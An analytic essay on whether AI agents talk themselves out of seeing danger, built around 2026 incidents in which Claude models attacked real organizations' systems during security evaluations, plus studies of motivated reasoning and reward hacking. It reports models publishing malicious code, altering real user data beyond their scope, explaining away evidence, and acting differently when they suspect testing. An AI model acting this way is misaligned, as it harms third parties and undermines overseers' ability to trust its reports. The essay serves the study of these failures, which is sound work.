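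An agent's failure to look for information would be weaker evidence of self-deception. A clear-sighted optimizer that doesn't care about harm would skip a free safety test because no result could change its decision, and one that faced a penalty for knowing would avoid the test deliberately. To learn anything from a skipped test, researchers would have to add and remove the penalty and see whether the agent's behavior changed. Reasoning that doesn't mention a problem is also ambiguous. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that when language models broke promises, their reasoning mostly showed little sign that they had noticed. This could happen if the models never considered whether they were breaking a promise, or if they talked themselves out of seeing it.

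Researchers who study AI models have a large advantage over those who study companies. They can give the same file to a thousand copies of one model, tell half of them that a bad finding will end the task, and compare the answers. They don't have to rely on hindsight or on documents chosen by lawyers. However, a model may recognize that it is being tested and answer more carefully than it would in real work.

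## Evidence of motivated disbelief in AI agents

In 2026, several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, broke into real organizations' computers during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic had full transcripts of what the models did and wrote, and it could rerun a model from any point in a transcript with the evidence changed. This makes it unusually easy to study whether an AI system can talk itself out of believing in a danger.

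In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other. The prompts also didn't list which systems were off limits. So each model started with a good reason to think that whatever it found belonged to the exercise.

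### Two accounts of the same break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributes the break-ins mainly to a "false belief" about where the models were. It calls them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure," meaning the fault lay mostly in the setup around the models. It notes that test designers often add realistic details, so a realistic target wouldn't by itself have shown a model that it had left the exercise. On this account, the models weighed the evidence fairly but reached the wrong conclusion, like managers who consider every report of a fire and still misjudge its cause.

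Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) replaced this explanation. By then the company had found a fourth incident and searched 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious. It wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed." It now saw two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, is very close to motivated disbelief. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. The legal meaning is narrower because it requires awareness of the risk.

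### Questioning a model about its own past

The researchers mostly read each model's chain of thought. They also cut transcripts off at chosen points, inserted a question from a human, such as whether the systems were real, and recorded the answer. To find out what had caused an action, they edited the evidence in the transcript, reran the model from that point many times and counted how often it repeated the action. They used tools that try to read a network's internal state as well. One describes the state in a paragraph, and another scores how closely it resembles the state that usually comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps."

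Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. But the reruns are probably better evidence of whether a model believes its own excuses. The economists who studied mortgage managers learned more from the houses the managers bought than from their emails, and Anthropic's July account went wrong by taking the models at their word. However, the edited evidence in the reruns may look unnatural, and the model can still see its earlier misbehavior.

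### Doubts that made no difference

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model first wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay," but then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. A model trained on older text might honestly find that date suspicious. But Claude Mythos 5 kept interpreting new evidence as part of a simulation, and when security companies' scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors.

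The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest.

This is like asking managers to judge a competitor's fire reports, because the copies had the same abilities as the original and no task to finish. But the copies also hadn't seen the prompt, which was good evidence that the internet was fake, and they answered a direct question that the original had to raise for itself. Some of the gap is therefore to be expected even if the original weighed the evidence fairly. If the prompt put the odds of a real internet at 1 to 1,000, it would take about ten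 independent signs that it was real, each doubling them, to bring the odds to even. The signs also weren't independent, since one very thorough simulation would produce them all.

The change in the model's answers over time is better evidence of bias. A fair reader who trusted the prompt should have been most confident in it at the start and less confident as contrary signs accumulated. The researchers stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, around the 70th of nearly 1,900 actions, it acknowledged this possibility about 88% of the time. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15%, although the model had seen far more of the real internet.

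The answers also changed sharply at two points where the system had replaced earlier parts of the transcript with a summary. After the first summary, acknowledgment fell to almost nothing and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second, it rose to about 40%. Anthropic doesn't explain these changes. Perhaps the first summary included the conclusion but not the doubts, much like NASA's two-page briefings, and the second left out part of the argument that it was a simulation.

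The researchers then added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificates, at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. With these signs, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. In one rerun it wrote that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless." Adding signs that the internet was fake didn't change what it did either.

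The model stopped publishing the package by its original route only when the researchers added a line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never used that route in those reruns, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

These two results rule out the simplest explanations. If Mythos 5 had sincerely believed it was in a simulation, it should have gone ahead less often once it doubted that belief. If it had known the internet was real and not cared, the added line should have made no difference. It behaved as if it could continue unless it was certain the target was real. That fits the half-sincere kind of motivated disbelief, and in the reruns where the model wrote that the target might be real and carried on, it also fits the legal meaning of recklessness. However, the added line also implied that the host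 was outside the exercise, so the model may have stopped because it had learned to respect the limits of a test, without considering the people it might hurt.

The agent's answers under questioning look less sincere. It once put the chance that the target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and cut it to 1% or 2%, though it had learned nothing new. In the cases where it had admitted that real harm was possible, pressing it further led it to claim certainty that there was no such risk 56% of the time, and to stop or limit its actions only 7% of the time. A person who really thought there was a 5% chance of attacking strangers' computers would expect to do so once in every twenty such attempts.

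The model also acknowledged harm more often when the researchers described their question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise). Anthropic calls the effect small, but it points toward lying, because a model that had fully convinced itself would give the same answer to everyone.

Readings of the model's internal state provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation, the description of its internal state referred to the environment as real. However, the tool that generates these descriptions sometimes includes made-up details. Descriptions of the model's answers sometimes included phrases like "building a justification for continuing," but the model was writing a justification, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

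Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, which Anthropic calls negligent. In five places, it noted that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real, but never before a harmful action. Its failure to check its own suspicions is willful blindness on Sarch's definition but not under *Global-Tech*, because the model did nothing to avoid finding out.

In another experiment, the model's own activity weakened the effect of a warning. When the researchers reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% if it had taken one more turn since, and 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Here Mythos 5 resembles NASA's waiver engineers, for whom each step made the next seem more normal, but it mostly skipped the analysis those engineers did.

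### A model that checked and got it wrong

The internal research model, an unreleased system about as capable as Mythos 5, did test whether the internet it could reach was real. After its target shut down partway through the exercise, it spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) reasoning about the question and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then attacked other organizations' systems, which it believed were other contestants' targets.

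While it was deliberating, the model counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real internet, 38% as signs of a simulation and most of the rest as ambiguous. A separate copy that saw the same evidence one piece at a time judged 66% of it to be signs of a real internet. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5 but arguably more revealing, because this time the model was weighing the same question that the researchers put to the copy. Some evidence did point to a simulation, since a well-known public data store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong answer 75% of the time, so the original error wasn't just bad luck.

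This comes closer to motivated disbelief than anything else in the four incidents. When the researchers later told the model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether that was biased, it conceded at least part of the point every time. In one answer, it admitted that it had held one kind of evidence to an impossibly high standard while taking the other at face value. But the question already contained the accusation, and a model that tends to agree with its questioner would have given the same answer.

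The model gave up when it had an easy way out, which is better evidence of a motive. In one set of reruns, the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It quit within four turns every time when restarted from the point where it found its target dead, but within ten turns only 40% of the time when restarted from the point where it was already debating whether the internet was real. So its bias may have depended on having no acceptable way to stop, and an exit seems to work better before a model has started to justify continuing.

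In July, Anthropic had been reassured by how this incident ended, with the model recognizing the name of a real company, declaring it out of scope and stopping. But when the researchers reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. If its decisions all depended on the same mistaken belief, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

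When the researchers asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real, it wrote in 225 of 300 answers that it would not. In 210 of those 225 it went on with its task anyway, usually because it argued that the target was simulated. Luban's test for willful ignorance is what the person would have done with full knowledge, and the model does fairly well on it. Reruns support its answer, since it always stopped when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the target was real, but without that help it did not read the evidence fairly.

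### A real target and no permission

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the hidden text on its assigned target, a fictional company, and then came across a real company with nearly the same name. It recognized that the website was real and wrote that the site's 433 users were real too. It attacked the site anyway, downloading and altering user records. It reasoned that the site must belong to the exercise because it could be reached from there and had the right name.

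When asked, the model said the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorized to access the system 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. It evidently had all the information it needed, but in reruns of the key moments, it raised the question of ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

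The model already thought the site was real, so it acted against the site in about two-thirds of reruns with or without more evidence of that. A notice on the site forbidding unauthorized access cut this to 23%, and nearly all the remaining cases were harmless reading of pages or data. A firm message from the operator stopped the actions completely.

Of all the models, Opus 4.7 seems closest to knowing indifference because it knew that it was dealing with real people's data, but an indifferent model would have ignored the notice. It was probably more like a contractor hired to work on one house who starts knocking down walls in the unlocked house next door because the street name matches. That is negligence if the model never considered whether it had permission, and its written reasoning suggests that it mostly didn't. But when the researchers gave it a choice of explanations, it put an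 average probability of 25% on the site belonging to an unrelated company. If it held that view while it was deleting records, it was reckless in the legal sense.

Anthropic hasn't studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth. That model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts, it attacked a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise, and it raised the possibility that the machine was unrelated in only 1% of its reasoning. It never claimed to be in a simulation or asked whether it had permission. This looks like negligence under pressure, much of which came from the broken command.

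Anthropic mentions an earlier business simulation in which Claude Fable 5 found a rationale for fixing prices, although it had previously called the practice unethical. The model seems to have known what price-fixing was and changed its view of whether it was wrong, rather than disbelieving a fact. This is closer to Kagan and Scholz's rule-breakers who later decide that the rule was silly, and to Geis's electrical executives, though a whole industry supplied the executives' excuse.

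METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents joined a mass attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July even though they recognized that it was outside the scope of their tasks. This is closer to knowing rule-breaking than to disbelief.

Each of the Claude incidents involved one copy working alone, so they can't show whether a group of agents would settle into shared denial, as colleagues do in Bénabou's model, or whether a warning would get lost between agents with different jobs.

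### Where the excuses come from

Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, but it did find milder versions. In about 2% to 4% of training episodes, its classifiers flagged a model for recognizing a constraint, arguing its way around it and breaking it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. In about a tenth, it dismissed a failure it couldn't explain. The overall rate didn't rise during training, so Anthropic doubts that its training directly rewards the habit.

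In a much smaller number of episodes, roughly one in 4,000 for Mythos 5, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake. The website was fake, because Anthropic trains its models largely in simulations. The company suspects that this training has biased them toward concluding they are in a simulation when they are unsure. If so, part of what looks like motivated disbelief may be a habit with no motive behind it at the time.

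Anthropic's finding seems to contradict *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, in which motivated reasoning grew during training in all five settings. Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer one kind of answer, such as an immediate payoff over a larger later one, or compliance with harmful requests over refusal. They then gave it written rules that required the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the model followed the rules less and spent more of its reasoning on explaining why its answer was consistent with them. In one case, its reasoning was that a racist essay would be good for society because angering people would raise awareness of racism.

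The two findings are compatible if the excuses come from a conflict between what training rewarded and what the rules say. Howe and Carroll created that conflict in every training example, while Anthropic tries to remove it. The excuses also appeared in settings with no moral content. A model trained to choose safe options argued that its safe choices satisfied rules that demanded risk, and a model trained to take risks did the reverse. Models therefore don't seem to need a conscience to make this kind of excuse, although the earlier argument about half-successful safety training suggested that having one might make the problem worse.

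However, Howe and Carroll used only one model and ran each experiment once. Another AI model judged how genuine the reasoning was, and when one of the researchers checked 50 of these judgments, 46 were within one point of the researcher's own on a five-point scale. A more serious problem is that their main prompt asked the model to say what it thought the correct answer was before working through the rules, which encourages anyone to defend their first answer. When they simply told the model to follow the rules, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less steadily.

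Howe and Carroll also note that a model can accurately record reasoning that was biased toward one answer from the start. A transcript alone therefore can't show whether Mythos 5 was lying.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for motivated reasoning in models' internal activity. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions, once plain and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they counted its reasoning as motivated. They then trained a probe, a statistical predictor that reads internal activity, to spot these cases, and kept only cases where the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

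The probe could often detect motivated reasoning before the model had written anything. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a motivated case higher than an unmotivated one, was between 65% and 82%. Guessing would give 50%. In one example, a probe could recover which answer the hint had favored almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning and near the end, but barely better than chance in the middle. Mirtaheri and Belkin read this as the model returning to the hinted answer as it finishes. The pattern suggests that at least some of the written reasoning defends an answer the model was already leaning toward.

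As Kunda might have predicted, models switched answers most often when the hint was an answer that they had supposedly already given and now had to explain. This resembles what happened to Mythos 5 after it committed to its plan. Models followed hints least on algebra problems, where a wrong answer is hard to justify, and more often on common-sense questions, where there is more room for argument.

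But the experiment differs considerably from cases of disbelief in harm. The questions had no stakes, and it can be sensible to consider an expert's suggestion, so the main fault was not mentioning it. A probe's success at predicting a switch also does not show that the activity it reads causes the switch.

### Newer models

Anthropic built simulations resembling the incidents and tested its models in them. One test used 12 scenarios and scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Another gave models a security exercise that they could solve only by going outside its stated limits, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software. A third used ordinary programming tasks that a model could finish only by getting outside its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in.

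| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | about 4.6 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 4.6 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | about 4 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | about 1.7 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the table, reason with much less bias than the others. This counts against the prediction that bias would persist as models became more capable. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos Preview, an earlier and less capable model, scored about 2.4, better than Mythos 5.

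The scores also don't track harmful behavior very well. Mythos 5 was no more biased than the Opus models before it, yet it took severely harmful actions at least twice as often. Opus 5 was much less biased than Opus 4.7 but took such actions somewhat more often. Anthropic warns against ranking its models too precisely on these tests, partly because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. Even so, a company that trained biased reasoning out of its models might remove some of their excuses for harmful behavior without stopping much of the behavior itself.

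Anthropic has run one experiment on reducing the bias. It took a half-trained version of Mythos 5, which scored about 5.2 on average, and continued training it with a wider set of exercises meant to teach good behavior. These included impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting that it couldn't finish. The resulting model scored about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic chose.

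Anthropic chose that version, which was trained without these exercises, over one trained with a few early ones. The chosen version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and the scores were generally comparable to Mythos Preview's. There was also weak evidence that the exercises made models lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. The company now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. Each part of its reasoning was defensible, but the waiver engineers also accepted a small deterioration each year because it was close to the last accepted result. A single decision isn't enough to show drift, and Anthropic published its decision, which heater companies rarely do.

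### A developer studying itself

Most of this evidence comes from the company that built and sells the models, which has an interest in customers trusting the newest ones. The company deserves some credit for revising its July account in a way that made its models look worse, and for publishing the Mythos 5 transcript. But General Motors also paid for an investigation of itself, and critics of that report mostly complained about questions the investigators didn't ask.

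Anthropic also relied heavily on AI models to classify its models' outputs, and couldn't check every judgment by hand. Grading errors matter less for comparisons than for single figures. If the grader missed a fifth of the outputs that deserved the label "real" in both conditions, the true figures would be higher than 79% and 1%, but the gap would remain. It would be a bigger problem if the original model's confident reasoning swayed the grader's labels, because the errors would then differ between the two conditions.

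The seven runs behind the four incidents are also a selected sample. Researchers studied them because something had gone wrong, as with the companies that the SEC accused, so the runs can't show how often a model in the same position would have stopped. The simulated tests partly make up for this, but in the security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 always wrote that the environment was simulated before doing anything harmful. Their belief was correct, so it was not motivated disbelief, even if they reached it too eagerly.

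A model that notices it is being tested might decide that nothing it does matters, as Mythos 5 did, or it might behave better because it thinks someone is checking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately reported that Mythos 5 had misbehaved toward a real software developer during one of the institute's tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realize they are being tested. Until that is settled, the lower rates in the table are weak evidence of how these models act when they think nobody is testing them.

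Anthropic has acknowledged the general problem. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as writing that a "safer" model is one that "scored better on a set of evals someone built." Anthropic suspects that much of the difference between its models in the sandbox test comes from a related fault, reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. There is some outside evidence on reward hacking. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the testing startup Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results suggest that recent Claude models cheat less than some competitors, but a model that doesn't cheat on tests can still misread a warning.

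The best check would be the independent investigation that Anthropic commissioned from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. Its initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

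METR has published two other assessments of Anthropic that readers could mistake for this one. In the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from a report Anthropic wrote. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but made no redactions. The second is a November report on how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents.
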